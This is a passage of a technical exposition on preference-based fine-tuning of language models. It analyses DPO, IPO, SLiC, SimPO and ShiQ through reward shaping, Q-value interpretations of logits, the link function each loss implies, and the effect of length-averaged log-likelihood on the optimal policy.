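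Rafailov and colleagues conclude that DPO can learn the optimal policy for any token reward, which is right given suitable data and successful optimization. They also write that DPO can learn any dense reward function, meaning one that gives rewards throughout the text, but this is true only up to shaping. For example, if a judge's true token reward is 1 for a correct final number and 0 for everything else, the log-ratios will generally not show that pattern.

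The tree has at least two natural readings. In the first, reward arrives only at the end of the text, as in ordinary RLHF. The log-ratio of 0.263 for the first token, a, is then entirely a change in value, from 0.357 at the prompt to 0.620. The next token, c, has a reward of 1, but the value falls from 0.620 to 0, so its log-ratio is 0.380. In the second reading, the log-ratios themselves are the token rewards, 0.263 for a and 0.380 for c, and the value of every state is zero. After a, for example, the value is ln(0.5e^0.380 + 0.5e^−0.620) = ln 1 = 0.

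There are also readings in between. For example, we could assign a reward of 0.5 to token a, and then 0.5 to c or −0.5 to d. Each cell of the table shows a token's reward plus the change in value.

| Token | Log-ratio | Reward at the end only | Log-ratio as reward | Half the reward for a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.263 | 0 + 0.263 | 0.263 + 0 | 0.5 − 0.237 |
| c after a | 0.380 | 1 − 0.620 | 0.380 + 0 | 0.5 − 0.120 |
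| d after a | −0.620 | 0 − 0.620 | −0.620 + 0 | −0.5 − 0.120 |
| b | −0.357 | 0 − 0.357 | −0.357 + 0 | 0 − 0.357 |
| c or d after b | 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |

All three readings predict the same preferences and have the same optimal policy, so no amount of preference data on whole completions can distinguish them. A high log-ratio may mean that the token is good in itself or that it leads toward something good. Course slides from the University of Toronto note, however, that setting Φ = V would make learning easy, since every state's optimal value would be zero and each action's immediate reward would already account for its consequences.

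The advantage is the same in every reading, but it is specific to a particular reference policy. This matters for proxy tuning, which steers a large model without training it. For each possible next token, developers compute the ratio of a small model's tuned to untuned probability and multiply the large model's probability by that ratio. Rafailov and colleagues interpret the ratio as an advantage supplied by the small model. But the advantage includes the value of the next state, which depends on what the reference policy would do there.

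Suppose the small model is the one in the tree, and the large model also chooses between a and b with equal probability but follows a with c only 10% of the time. Multiplying the large model's probabilities by the small model's ratios raises the probability of a to 65%. With the large model as the reference, the best policy chooses a only 54% of the time, because the reward is harder to reach after a. We get the same 54% if we treat the small model's log-ratios as token rewards and solve the Bellman equation again for the large model. The log-ratios are therefore safe to transfer as rewards, but are only approximate as advantages.

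### Is a language model a Q-function?

The subtitle of the 2024 paper states that a language model is secretly a Q-function. The claim concerns the model's logits, the numbers ℓ(s,a) that it computes for every possible next token. To turn them into probabilities, the model exponentiates them and divides by their sum:

π(a|s) = exp(ℓ(s,a) − v_ℓ(s)), where v_ℓ(s) = ln Σ_a exp ℓ(s,a).

This has the same form as the optimal policy in the 2024 paper, where Q includes the term β ln π_ref(a|s). We can therefore set that Q equal to βℓ and V equal to βv_ℓ, and solve the Bellman equation for the token reward. By the lemma, a solution always exists. In this sense every language model is an optimal Q-function, even an untrained one with random logits, so we can't infer what a model has learned from this fact alone.

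The logits also contain a free constant in each state. If we add 5 to both logits after a, the probabilities of c and d don't change, but the implied value of that state rises by 5β. The implied reward for a falls by 5β, and those for c and d rise by the same amount. As Rafailov and colleagues note, this is potential-based shaping, with the constant as the potential. The constant therefore determines which reading in the table follows from the logits. If the logits equal the log-probabilities, v_ℓ is zero everywhere and the implied token reward is the log-ratio. If we add V(s)/β to the log-probabilities in each state, the policy stays the same, but the implied reward arrives only at the end.

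The DPO loss and the usual pretraining loss depend on the logits only through log-probabilities, so the choice of constants does not affect either loss. The constants may drift during training because all the logits depend on shared parameters, but neither loss pushes them toward a meaningful value. The quantity βv_ℓ(s) computed from a DPO model therefore cannot be read as the expected future reward, because training does not determine its value.

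The reference term can also reverse the ranking of answers. In the prime-number example with β = 1, the reward is 1 after "No" and 0 after "Yes". With β ln π_ref included, the action values become 1 + ln 0.2 = −0.609 for "No" and ln 0.8 = −0.223 for "Yes". The worse answer has the higher "Q-value" because the reference policy was four times as likely to give it. Subtracting β ln π_ref(a|s) restores the correct order. The differences between token values in the same state are then meaningful, but their common level still depends on the free constant.

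### Training logits to be Q-values

Clavier and colleagues wanted the logits to be actual Q-values so they could train a language model with a form of Q-learning. Their method, ShiQ (short for "shifted Q"), uses single completions with known rewards, whereas DPO uses preference pairs. They developed it in four theorems, each giving a different equation whose unique solution yields the optimal policy. With no discount, the equations are as follows.

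Theorem 1 is the ordinary equation for Q without the reference term: q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s′). A network could learn q by minimizing the squared difference between the two sides, but generating text would then also require the reference model.

Theorem 2 moves the reference term into the learned function g = q/β + ln π_ref, which satisfies

βg(s,a) = r(s,a) + β ln π_ref(a|s) + βv_g(s′).

The optimal policy is now the softmax of g, so the logits are Q-values in the sense of the 2024 paper, divided by β. One problem remains at the start of training. If every reward is zero, the reference policy is already optimal, so a model that starts from the reference logits should not change. But with those logits, the two sides of the equation differ by β(v_ref(s′) − v_ref(s)), where v_ref is the log-sum v_ℓ for the reference logits.

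For example, suppose the reference logits in the tree are 3 and 3 at the prompt, and 1 and 1 after a. Both pairs give probabilities of 0.5, but their log-sums are 3.69 and 1.69. With β = 1, the equation therefore fails by 2 on the first token, although there is nothing to improve. Training would change the logits to remove this mismatch and would probably disturb the policy.

Theorem 3 removes the mismatch by subtracting the reference logits:

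β(ℓ(s,a) − ℓ_ref(s,a)) = r(s,a) + β(v_ℓ(s′) − v_ref(s′)).

When all rewards are zero, ℓ = ℓ_ref now solves the equation exactly. Clavier and colleagues derive the equation by shaping the reward with a multiple of v_ref as the potential. They draw on Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, which proves that a learner given shaped rewards makes the same updates as one whose initial Q-values include the potential.

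If ℓ = ℓ_ref + q/β, then v_ℓ(s) = v_ref(s) + V(s)/β, and the equation reduces to the one in Theorem 1. So β(ℓ − ℓ_ref) is the Q-function without the reference term, and β(v_ℓ − v_ref) is the value function. The claim that the logits are a Q-function is most useful when applied to their change during training, and it holds there provided training has also fixed the constants.

Theorem 4 turns the one-step equation into a condition on the rest of the text. Like Nachum and colleagues, Clavier and colleagues sum along the path from any state s_t to the end, and the intermediate values cancel:

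β(v_ℓ(s_t) − v_ref(s_t)) = Σ_{k≥t} ( r(s_k,a_k) − β ln[π_ℓ(a_k|s_k)/π_ref(a_k|s_k)] ).

The summed equation speeds up learning when the only reward comes at the end. With the one-step equation and a separate table entry for each logit, the first update changes only the last token's logits and the second reaches the token before it, so the reward affects the first token of a 500-token answer only after 500 updates. The summed equation connects every token to the final reward at once. It also holds for any completion the reference policy could produce, so the training data can come from another model, with no correction for how that model sampled it.

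The ShiQ loss adds up the squared violations of this equation over all positions. For a reward given to the whole completion, it is

loss = Σ_t ( R(x,y) − β ln[π_ℓ(y_≥t|s_t)/π_ref(y_≥t|s_t)] − β(v_ℓ(s_t) − v_ref(s_t)) )²,

averaged over the data, where y_≥t is the completion from token t onward. For "ac" at the optimum, the term at the prompt is 1 − 0.643 − 0.357 = 0, and the term after a is 1 − 0.380 − 0.620 = 0. If we now add 5 to both logits after a, the policy stays the same, but the second term becomes −5 and contributes 25 to the loss. DPO has no such term, so the shift would leave its loss unchanged.

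ShiQ can fix the constants because its loss uses additional information, a reward for each token. If only a sequence reward is available, Clavier and colleagues assign it to the last token, which selects one of the readings in the table before training starts. The uniqueness result also requires data that cover every completion the reference policy could produce. No real dataset covers them all, so in practice the logits of a ShiQ model can only approximate Q-values.

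The methods in this family differ mainly in how they handle V(x) = β ln Z(x), where Z(x) is a sum over all completions. DPO cancels V(x) by comparing two completions, as does CoPG, an earlier method that uses completions with known rewards. DRO, another method for single completions, trains a second network to predict V(x). ShiQ obtains it as β(v_ℓ(x) − v_ref(x)), which takes little compute because it requires only two sums over the vocabulary. These sums are enough because, at the optimum, the logits for the first token already contain the values of everything that can follow.

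A simplified version of ShiQ keeps only the loss term for the prompt. Clavier and colleagues prove that any logits minimizing this loss give the optimal policy, but they leave open whether those logits are unique. They are not unique, because adding the same constant to all the logits after the token a changes neither the policy nor v_ℓ(x). A model can therefore have the optimal policy and the correct value at the prompt while its later logits are useless as Q-values.

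In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, this simplified version performed about as well as the full one, so making the later logits into Q-values brought no visible gain for a single answer with one final reward. But the model did worse without the subtraction of v_ref, and the reward did not spread through the answer when only the one-step equation was used.

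The token-level loss was more useful when there were intermediate rewards. On BFCL-V3, a benchmark in which a model calls software tools over several turns, ShiQ used the reward of each turn and outperformed the multi-turn versions of DPO and CoPG. The test set had only 40 examples, so the size of that advantage is uncertain.

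## What the choice of loss function determines

The operator assigns a best policy to each reward, but the loss function determines which reward fits the labels. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, replaced the −ln σ in DPO's loss with a general convex function h that slopes downward at zero:

loss = h(R(x,y⁺) − R(x,y⁻)).

For any h, the substitution that produces the DPO loss turns this loss on the reward into a loss on the policy. Tang and colleagues proved that the policy minimizing the policy loss is the best penalized policy for the reward that minimizes the reward loss. We can therefore find the reward first and then apply the usual formula for π_R.

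### The reward gap that each loss fits

Suppose judges prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability p, and let z = R(x,y₁) − R(x,y₂). The average loss on this pair is p h(z) + (1 − p) h(−z). At the minimum its derivative is zero, so

p h′(z) = (1 − p) h′(−z).

Solving for z gives the link function, which converts a preference probability into a reward gap.

For DPO's logistic loss, h′(z) = −σ(−z), so the condition becomes p σ(−z) = (1 − p) σ(z). Since σ(z)/σ(−z) = e^z, the solution is z = ln(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds of the preference.

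Identity preference optimization (IPO) uses a squared loss, which Grinsztajn and colleagues write as h(z) = (1/2 − z)². The condition is p(1/2 − z) = (1 − p)(1/2 + z), so z = p − 1/2.

Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) uses the hinge loss, h(z) = max(0, 1 − z), which is zero once the preferred completion leads by 1. For z between −1 and 1, the average loss is 1 − (2p − 1)z, which falls as z grows if most judges prefer y₁. Beyond z = 1, only the minority's labels add to the loss, and it rises with z. The fitted gap is therefore 1 for any majority that isn't unanimous.

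| Loss | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 0.41 | 2.20 | 4.60 | infinite |
| Squared (IPO) | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | 1 | 1 | 1 | any value ≥ 1 |

The hinge row describes the form of SLiC that Tang and colleagues analyze. The original loss, as given in *3D-Properties* (2024), has no reference policy and includes a supervised term that raises the probability of the preferred completion. Removing the reference policy changes the operator as well as the loss.

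For closely contested pairs, DPO and IPO differ mainly in scale. The log-odds are close to 4(p − 1/2) when p is near one half, so DPO with a given β fits almost the same log-ratios as IPO with β/4. Tang and colleagues show that every smooth h behaves like a squared loss near z = 0, with a rescaled β. In their summarization experiments, which used an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the judge, IPO performed best at a β of about 1 and most other losses at about 10. Once they tuned β, the losses reached similar peak performance at similar divergences from the reference policy. Comparing two losses at the same β can therefore be misleading.

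### Unanimous labels

The largest difference is at p = 1. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that no finite gap z then minimizes the logistic loss, because a larger gap always lowers it. The log-ratio gap, z/β, is therefore infinite in the limit too, and the limiting policy gives the rejected completion zero probability however large β is.

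Small datasets make this problem common. If judges prefer y₁ 80% of the time, five labels will all favor it about a third of the time. Many datasets contain only one comparison per prompt, and a single label is always unanimous. In one experiment, Azar and colleagues trained a policy over three completions on one label for each pair: a over b, b over c, and a over c. DPO moved all the probability to a at every β they tried. With β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, IPO's minimum has a log-probability gap of 1/3 between neighboring completions, which gives probabilities of 45%, 32% and 23%.

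A separate reward model trained with the logistic loss has the same infinite optimum. Azar and colleagues argue that this affects RLHF less in practice because developers regularize the reward model and it underfits, which keeps its rewards finite as a side effect. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection. Azar and colleagues also prove that when the logistic loss does have a minimum, DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy, whether or not the Bradley-Terry model holds.

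IPO avoids the divergence by optimizing a different reward. Azar and colleagues define the objective as the probability that judges prefer the policy's completion to one sampled from a fixed distribution μ, minus the usual KL penalty. The reward of a completion y is its average win rate against μ, which cannot exceed 1. If μ samples each of two completions half the time and judges always prefer the first, the win rates are 3/4 and 1/4, counting a comparison of a completion with itself as half a win. Their difference is the 0.5 in the table.

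They also object to how much weight the log-odds give to small improvements. Raising a preference probability from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.41 to the reward gap, and so does raising it from 0.99 to 0.9933. Whether that is a flaw depends on what the labels mean. If the labels record taste, the second improvement seems worth less than the first. But suppose every judge prefers "No" as the answer to "Is 9 a prime number?", and the reference policy gives that answer a probability of 0.2. DPO's limiting policy always answers "No", which is what we want. IPO's policy answers "No" only 29% of the time at β = 1, and reaches 97% only when β is lowered to about 0.1.

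DPO is easier to defend when the Bradley-Terry model holds with finite rewards, because no true preference probability is then exactly 1 and the log-odds equal the true reward gap for every pair. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that minimizing the logistic loss recovers the true probability for every pair in the data, regardless of how often each pair occurs, provided the model can represent those probabilities. The divergence then comes from having too few labels, and more labels or early stopping can reduce it.

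The squared loss has no such guarantee. Suppose three completions have Bradley-Terry rewards of 4, 2 and 0. IPO's target gaps are 0.38 for each neighboring pair and 0.48 for the outer pair, but in any reward the outer gap must equal the sum of the other two, which here is 0.76. *Cal-DPO* (2024) lists not requiring the Bradley-Terry model as a potential advantage of IPO and SLiC. Their objectives don't require it and make sense for any preferences, but that doesn't mean the methods can reproduce every preference.

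IPO's bound also applies only to gaps between completions in the data. Azar and colleagues give an example in which μ covers two of three possible completions. The loss fixes the ratio of the policy's probabilities for those two but leaves the third probability free, so a policy that almost always produces the third completion can still minimize it. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports that models trained with either DPO or IPO on helpfulness and harmlessness data became significantly worse on unrelated benchmarks of mathematics and common sense.

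### Adding a margin

Some methods demand that the preferred completion win by a certain amount. SimPO subtracts a target margin m inside the logistic loss, giving −ln σ(z − m) when the label favors y₁ and −ln σ(−z − m) when it favors y₂. Averaging the two and setting the derivative to zero gives

p σ(m − z) = (1 − p) σ(m + z).

With m = 0, this is the DPO condition. With m = 1, the fitted gap is 0.73 at p = 0.6, 3.10 at p = 0.9 and 5.59 at p = 0.99. The margin increases the gap by almost its full value for lopsided pairs, by less for close ones and not at all for an even split. The gap is still infinite at p = 1.

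The margin m appears only in the function applied to z, so it changes the link but not the operator, and the best policy for a given reward is still π_R. SimPO also drops the reference policy and averages log-probabilities over length, and these changes do affect the operator.

If judges follow the Bradley-Terry model, a margin distorts the reward. With m = 1, a true reward gap of 1 is fitted as 1.65 and a true gap of 2 as 2.88. For three completions spaced 1 apart, the two smaller fitted gaps add up to 3.30 instead of 2.88, so no reward can match all three gaps. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) describe the margin losses in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* as surrogates, not normalized likelihoods. At z = 0 and m = 1, for example, σ(z − m) and σ(−z − m) add up to only 0.54. The Rao-Kupper model, an extension of Bradley-Terry, assigns the missing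 0.46 to ties, but ordinary preference data contain no ties.

In IPO and SLiC, changing the margin m is equivalent to changing β. IPO's squared loss (m − z)² gives z = m(2p − 1), so doubling m doubles every log-ratio, as halving β would. The same holds for SLiC's hinge loss max(0, m − z). It does not hold for the logistic loss, where changing the margin scales some gaps by a larger factor than others.

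A margin can also vary between pairs. ODPO, as *AMaPO* (2025) describes it, sets each pair's margin to the difference between two scores from an external reward model, so the fitted gap depends on that model as well as on p. Khorasani and colleagues base the margin on how strongly the annotator preferred the winner, and also divide z by a learned noise scale q for each prompt. Without a margin, dividing z by q is the same as replacing β with β/q for that prompt, so we cannot tell from the labels whether the judges were noisy or the reward gaps were small. Known margins sometimes make it possible to distinguish the two, but Khorasani and colleagues prove that it is never possible with only one comparison per prompt.

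### When no reward fits every pair

Suppose judges prefer A to B 55% of the time, A to C 55% of the time, and B to C 95% of the time. These preferences contain no cycle, but no Bradley-Terry reward fits them. If one did, the log-odds of A over B, B over C, and C over A would add up to zero, because each reward enters the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Here they are 0.20, 2.94 and −0.20, which add up to 2.94.

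*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* turns this into a general test. The "triangle-curl" is the average square of such sums over random triples of completions, and it is zero exactly when a Bradley-Terry reward exists. If it is positive, and the true and fitted preference probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, the loss has a floor that a larger model cannot remove. The test requires good estimates of all three preference probabilities in a triangle, which a dataset with one pair per prompt cannot provide.

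Pukdee and colleagues show that even when no exact fit exists, the logistic loss minimizes the KL divergence from the true preference probabilities to the fitted ones, averaged over pairs in proportion to how often they occur. Setting the derivative with respect to each completion's reward to zero shows that the completion's average fitted win rate must equal its average observed win rate. If all three pairs in the example are equally common, DPO fits rewards that put B 0.44 above A and A 0.89 above C. Because B beats C so heavily, the fitted model predicts that 61% of judges prefer B to A, although 55% prefer A.

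IPO gives the same order, with gaps of 0.1 and 0.2. IPO and DPO always rank completions the same way when both completions in each pair are sampled independently from the same distribution μ and the logistic loss has a finite minimum. IPO's reward is the average win rate against μ. In DPO, a completion's fitted average win rate increases with its reward, so matching the observed win rates produces the same ranking. The hinge loss ties A and B and puts C one point behind.

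*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that IPO's ranking can depend on μ. In the example, A moves ahead of B if C makes up less than a ninth of the sampled completions. A bad answer that neither policy should produce can therefore determine which of two better answers ranks higher. If one completion beats every other head to head, some μ makes IPO rank it first, but Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed μ does this for every such set of preferences. The order does not depend on μ if preferences do not weaken with distance in the ranking, so that judges prefer A to C at least as often as A to B or B to C. Bradley-Terry preferences have this property.

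When preferences form a cycle, the rewards depend even more on how completions are sampled. Suppose judges prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 90% of the time. Under uniform sampling, all three rewards are equal, and both DPO and IPO return the reference policy. If A makes up 60% of the samples and B and C 20% each, C has the highest reward because it usually beats the most common completion. If B makes up 60% instead, and A and C 20% each, A has the highest reward.

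Azar and colleagues report an example with four completions in which IPO favors one that beats each of the others 75% of the time, while DPO favors one that beats one rival 99% of the time and the other two 25% of the time. If all pairs were equally common, minimizing the DPO loss would not favor this completion, because the one IPO favors has a higher average win rate. The result presumably comes from uneven sampling or unfinished training.

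Pooling judges can produce cyclic preferences even when each judge is consistent. If three equal groups rank the completions A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two thirds of judges prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Pooling also hides how strongly people feel. Suppose half the judges have a reward gap of 4 between two completions and the other half are indifferent. The average gap is 2, but the pooled preference probability is 0.74, so DPO fits a gap of only 1.05. IPO's reward counts every judge's choices equally, which gives it a clear meaning for a mixed population, but it also ignores strength of feeling.

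Developers can guarantee that a Bradley-Terry reward exists by sampling each prompt's preferred and rejected completions independently from two distributions, such as a stronger and a weaker model, as Pukdee and colleagues prove. The reward is the log of the ratio of the stronger model's probability for the completion to the weaker model's. If the weaker model is also the reference policy and β = 1, DPO's optimal policy is exactly the stronger model. The reward measures how typical a text is of the stronger model compared with the weaker one, so it also reflects any differences in style that have nothing to do with quality.

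## How averaging the log-likelihood changes the optimal policy

The losses compared above infer different reward gaps from the same labels, but they all give the same optimal policy, π_R, for a given reward. Dividing each completion's log-ratio by its length changes that optimal policy without changing how reward gaps are inferred from labels.

In supervised fine-tuning, dividing the log-likelihood by length only changes how much weight each example gets. The effect is harder to predict in a contrastive loss, which passes the log-ratios of two completions, often of different lengths, through one nonlinear function. Grinsztajn and colleagues point out that RRHF, an earlier ranking method, used averaged log-likelihoods without a stated reason. Hugging Face's implementation of IPO also averages them, although the paper that introduced IPO does not discuss averaging. Grinsztajn and colleagues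 set out to derive the averaged loss from a policy optimization problem.

### Two operators on policies

The derivation treats one prompt at a time, so we can leave x out of the notation. The policy operator T_R turns any policy π into the policy that is optimal for R when the penalty pulls toward π:

(T_R π)(y) = π(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z′, where Z′ makes the probabilities sum to one.

DPO's solution is T_R π_ref. The averaging operator F takes the |y|-th root of each completion's probability and renormalizes:

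(F π)(y) = π(y)^(1/|y|) / Z.

The root is the geometric mean of the completion's token probabilities. Suppose a prompt has four possible completions, two with 2 tokens and two with 10, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.25. The geometric mean is 0.5 for the short completions and 0.871 for the long ones. After normalization, F π_ref gives each short completion a probability of 0.182 and each long one 0.318.

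Grinsztajn and colleagues propose the policy F⁻¹ T_R F π_ref. F normalizes the reference policy for length, T_R finds the best policy relative to that normalized reference, and F⁻¹ converts the result back to ordinary probabilities. They call the T_R step length-agnostic because it acts only on length-normalized probabilities.

To get a loss, apply F to both sides of π = F⁻¹ T_R F π_ref, which gives F π = T_R F π_ref. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

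R(y) = (β/|y|) ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] + c,

where c collects the logarithms of the three normalizing constants. It is the same for every completion of the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract the rejected completion's reward from the preferred one's. With any outer function h, the loss is therefore

loss = h( (β/|y⁺|) ln[π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)] − (β/|y⁻|) ln[π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)] ).

Both F and T_R turn one distribution over whole completions into another. Neither is a Bellman operator, which updates the values of states. The paper also does not change how values pass from each token to the previous one. Finding the next-token probabilities of F π would require a sum over every possible continuation. To interpret the averaged loss at the token level, we need a Bellman equation with the same optimal policy as the loss, so we first need to find that policy.

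### Undoing the average

Suppose we know μ = F π and want to recover π. By the definition of F, π(y) = (Z μ(y))^|y|. The constant Z depends on π, which we don't have, but the probabilities of π must sum to one. So

(F⁻¹ μ)(y) = (k μ(y))^|y|, with k chosen so that the sum over all completions is 1.

The sum grows continuously from zero without limit as k increases, so exactly one k makes it equal 1, and F is a bijection, as Grinsztajn and colleagues state. But they give the inverse as proportional to μ(y)^|y|, which is correct when all completions have the same length L, because k^L is then a common factor that normalization absorbs. Otherwise, k^|y| scales completions of different lengths differently.

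The error can be large, as the four completions show. With k equal to 2.741, the exact inverse returns 0.25 for each completion. If we raise 0.182 to the power 2 and 0.318 to the power 10 and then rescale, the two short completions together receive 99.97% of the probability. No reward has entered the calculation yet, so the composition should return the reference policy. The averaged loss is unaffected because its derivation never uses the formula for F⁻¹, but finding the optimal policy under that loss does require the exact inverse.

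Both operators also need completions to have a maximum length. Malladi (2024), in *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning*, notes that even DPO's partition function may not exist without this limit, unless the reward decays with length. The problem is worse for F. If a policy chooses every token uniformly from a vocabulary of K tokens, each completion has a geometric mean token probability of 1/K regardless of length, so Z is infinite when there are infinitely many completions.

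### Length multiplies quality

Raising both sides of F π = T_R F π_ref to the power |y| and collecting the constants gives the optimal policy of the averaged loss:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp( |y| (R(y) − c)/β ), with c chosen so that the probabilities sum to one.

The sum falls as c rises. It is at least 1 when c equals the lowest reward and at most 1 when c equals the highest, so exactly one c makes the sum equal 1, and it lies between those rewards. The standard solution has the same form, but without the factor |y| and with the value V(x) in place of c.

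Each token of a completion therefore contributes (R(y) − c)/β to its log-ratio. Additional tokens raise the completion's probability further relative to the reference policy if its reward is above c, and lower it further if its reward is below c. If every completion has the same reward, c equals that reward and the reference policy is optimal. If every completion has the same length L, averaging only replaces β with β/L.

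Now suppose one short and one long completion are good, with a reward of 1, and the other two are bad, with a reward of 0. The table compares the summed loss at β = 1 with the averaged loss at β = 5, where c = 0.690.

| Completion | Tokens | Reward | Summed, β = 1 | Averaged, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short good | 2 | 1 | 0.366 | 0.283 |
| Long good | 10 | 1 | 0.366 | 0.464 |
| Short bad | 2 | 0 | 0.134 | 0.190 |
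| Long bad | 10 | 0 | 0.134 | 0.063 |

The two policies give good completions about the same total probability, 73% and 75%. With the summed loss, completions of equal quality are equally likely. With the averaged loss, the long good completion is 1.6 times as likely as the short good one, and the short bad completion is three times as likely as the long bad one, although judges have no preference within either pair.

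With averaging, every good completion gains 0.062 in log-probability per token and every bad one loses 0.138, regardless of length. The total change in a completion's log-probability therefore grows with its length.

A β for the summed log-likelihood has no exact equivalent for the averaged one. The divergence from the reference policy is 0.111 in the summed column and 0.184 in the averaged one. Khorasani and colleagues, who also tested a length-normalized loss, likewise note that calibrating the two coefficients numerically does not equalize the KL regularization.

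The constant c also keeps the optimal policy π* from depending on where we put the zero of the reward. The policy should not depend on that choice, because preference data identify rewards only up to a shift. If we add 5 to every reward, c rises by 5 and π* stays the same. Ordinary RLHF with the reward |y|R(y) lacks this property. At β = 5, it would give the long good completion a probability of 0.679 with rewards of 1 and 0, but 0.356 with rewards of 0 and −1, which describe the same preferences.

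Lowering β does not remove the effect of length. As β approaches zero, the optimal policy under both losses puts all the probability on the good completions. With the summed loss, the probability is split evenly, in proportion to the reference policy, while with the averaged loss, 31% goes to the short completion and 69% to the long one.

### Does averaging remove length bias?

Length averaging remains in use. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes DPO with averaged log-ratios and β = 5. According to the report, dividing by length removes the bias that the summed margin has when two completions differ in length.

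A given change per token adds up over a longer completion in the summed loss but not in the averaged one. At the optimum, however, the labels determine the implicit reward gap under either loss. The summed loss fits a gap of 1 with equal log-ratios for long and short good completions, while the averaged loss fits the same gap with unequal log-ratios, so averaging moves the effect of length from the reward formula to the policy.

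Averaging does not correct labels that favor longer completions either. Suppose two completions are equally good and equally likely under the reference policy, but the judge's reward grows by 0.1 per token, so a 2-token completion receives 0.2 and a 10-token one receives 1. The optimal policy produces the longer completion 69% of the time with the summed loss at β = 1 and 62% of the time with the averaged loss at β = 5. Both policies have learned the judge's bias, although the effect is smaller with the averaged loss at these settings.

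Malladi offers a derivation as intuition for why averaging might help with this kind of bias. A model that labels preference data often favors longer answers, so Malladi writes its reward as |y| r*(y), where r* is the length-free quality we want, and sets r* equal to the average log-likelihood. But the labels still follow |y| r*, so a policy that fits them exactly has an average log-likelihood of |y| r*(y) plus a constant, instead of r*(y). Averaging would recover r* only if the labeling model had compared the answers by r*.

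### The best rate per token

DPO's optimal policy maximizes expected reward minus a penalty. The averaged loss has a corresponding objective, and c is its maximum. For any policy π, define

A(π) = ( E_π[|y| R(y)] − β KL(π, π_ref) ) / E_π[|y|].

To prove that π* maximizes A, take the logarithm of the formula for π* and use it to compute the divergence from π to π*:

KL(π, π*) = KL(π, π_ref) − E_π[|y| (R(y) − c)]/β.

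Multiplying by β, dividing by the average length and rearranging gives

A(π) = c − β KL(π, π*) / E_π[|y|].

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π = π*. So no policy has a rate above c, and only π* reaches it.

In the example with β = 5, the reference policy has a rate of 0.5, the summed loss's policy 0.639, and π* 0.690. Always giving the long good completion has a rate of 0.307, because the regularization penalty of 5 ln 4, or 6.93, is subtracted from a total reward of 10. Always giving the short good completion has a rate of −2.47, because the same penalty exceeds its total reward of 2.

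A(π) is the long-run average reward per token if a model answered the same prompt repeatedly and each token received the quality R of its completion as reward. The penalty for preferring a completion applies once per completion, so a longer completion spreads it over more tokens. This is why the split is uneven as β approaches zero. Once only good completions remain, the policies differ only in their divergence per token. An even split has a divergence of 0.693 over an average of 6 tokens, or 0.116 per token. The 31–69 split has a larger divergence, 0.770, but it averages 7.55 tokens, so its divergence per token is lower, at 0.102.

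Whether this goal makes sense depends on what R measures. If R measures value per token, such as the density of useful information, then |y|R is the value of the whole answer, and maximizing value per token is sensible when reading time or computation is scarce. But judges usually compare whole answers, and a person who asks one question has no obvious reason to count a good ten-token answer five times as heavily as a good two-token answer.

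### A Bellman equation with a charge for every token

We can now find the token-level equation. Choose token rewards that add up to |y|R(y) over each completion, for example by paying the whole amount with the end token. Then charge c for every token:

V(s) = β ln Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp( (r(s,a) − c + V(s′))/β ), with V = 0 after the last token.

For any c, backward induction gives the value of every state. Repeated substitution, as in the ordinary case, gives the value of the prompt:

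V(x) = β ln Σ_y π_ref(y) exp( |y| (R(y) − c)/β ).

The sum must equal 1 for π* to be a probability distribution, so the correct value of c is the one for which V(x) = 0. V(x) is positive if c is too low and negative if c is too high, so on a small tree we could find c by trial and error.

Suppose the first token in the example determines which of the four completions follows. The action value of each first token is then the completion's total reward minus its total charge. This is 2 − 2(0.690) = 0.62 for the short good completion, 10 − 10(0.690) = 3.10 for the long good one, −1.38 for the short bad one and −6.90 for the long bad one. Dividing these values by β = 5, taking exponentials and multiplying by 0.25 gives the averaged column of the table. These probabilities sum to one without normalization, which confirms that V(x) = 0.

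The per-token penalty c is the reward per token available from another answer, so a continuation is worth its length only if it adds at least c per token.

Equations of this kind come from the theory of average-reward decision processes, which never end and where the aim is to maximize reward per step. *A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes* gives the optimality equation for such processes with a KL penalty toward a baseline policy. It has the same form as the equation above, and the amount subtracted at each step is the highest achievable average reward per step after the penalty. Like the ordinary undiscounted equation, it determines the values only up to an additive constant. Text generation becomes such a process if we return the model to the prompt whenever it writes the end token. The state after the end token is then the prompt, so the two have the same value,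 and setting that value to zero fixes the constant.

We can also treat the whole completion as one action that takes |y| steps. *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Average-reward Q-learning with Options* (Saha, Deb and colleagues, 2026) studies actions with variable durations. Its rate is the expected total reward divided by the expected total duration, and its optimality equation subtracts this rate multiplied by an action's expected duration. The paper uses no KL penalty. If we add one, with |y|R(y) as the reward and |y| as the duration, we get π*, so the token and sequence levels agree here as they do for the standard operator.

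This interpretation holds only if the model returns to the same prompt after each answer. If each answer led to a new prompt, as in a real deployment, there would be one rate c for all prompts and a separate value V(x) for each. The log-ratio of a completion would then be (|y|(R − c) − V(x))/β. Dividing by |y| makes the last term proportional to V(x)/|y|, which does not cancel between completions of different lengths. The averaged loss therefore maximizes quality per token separately for each prompt, with a different rate c(x) each time, rather than across the model's whole workload.

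### Averaging the penalty is a different problem

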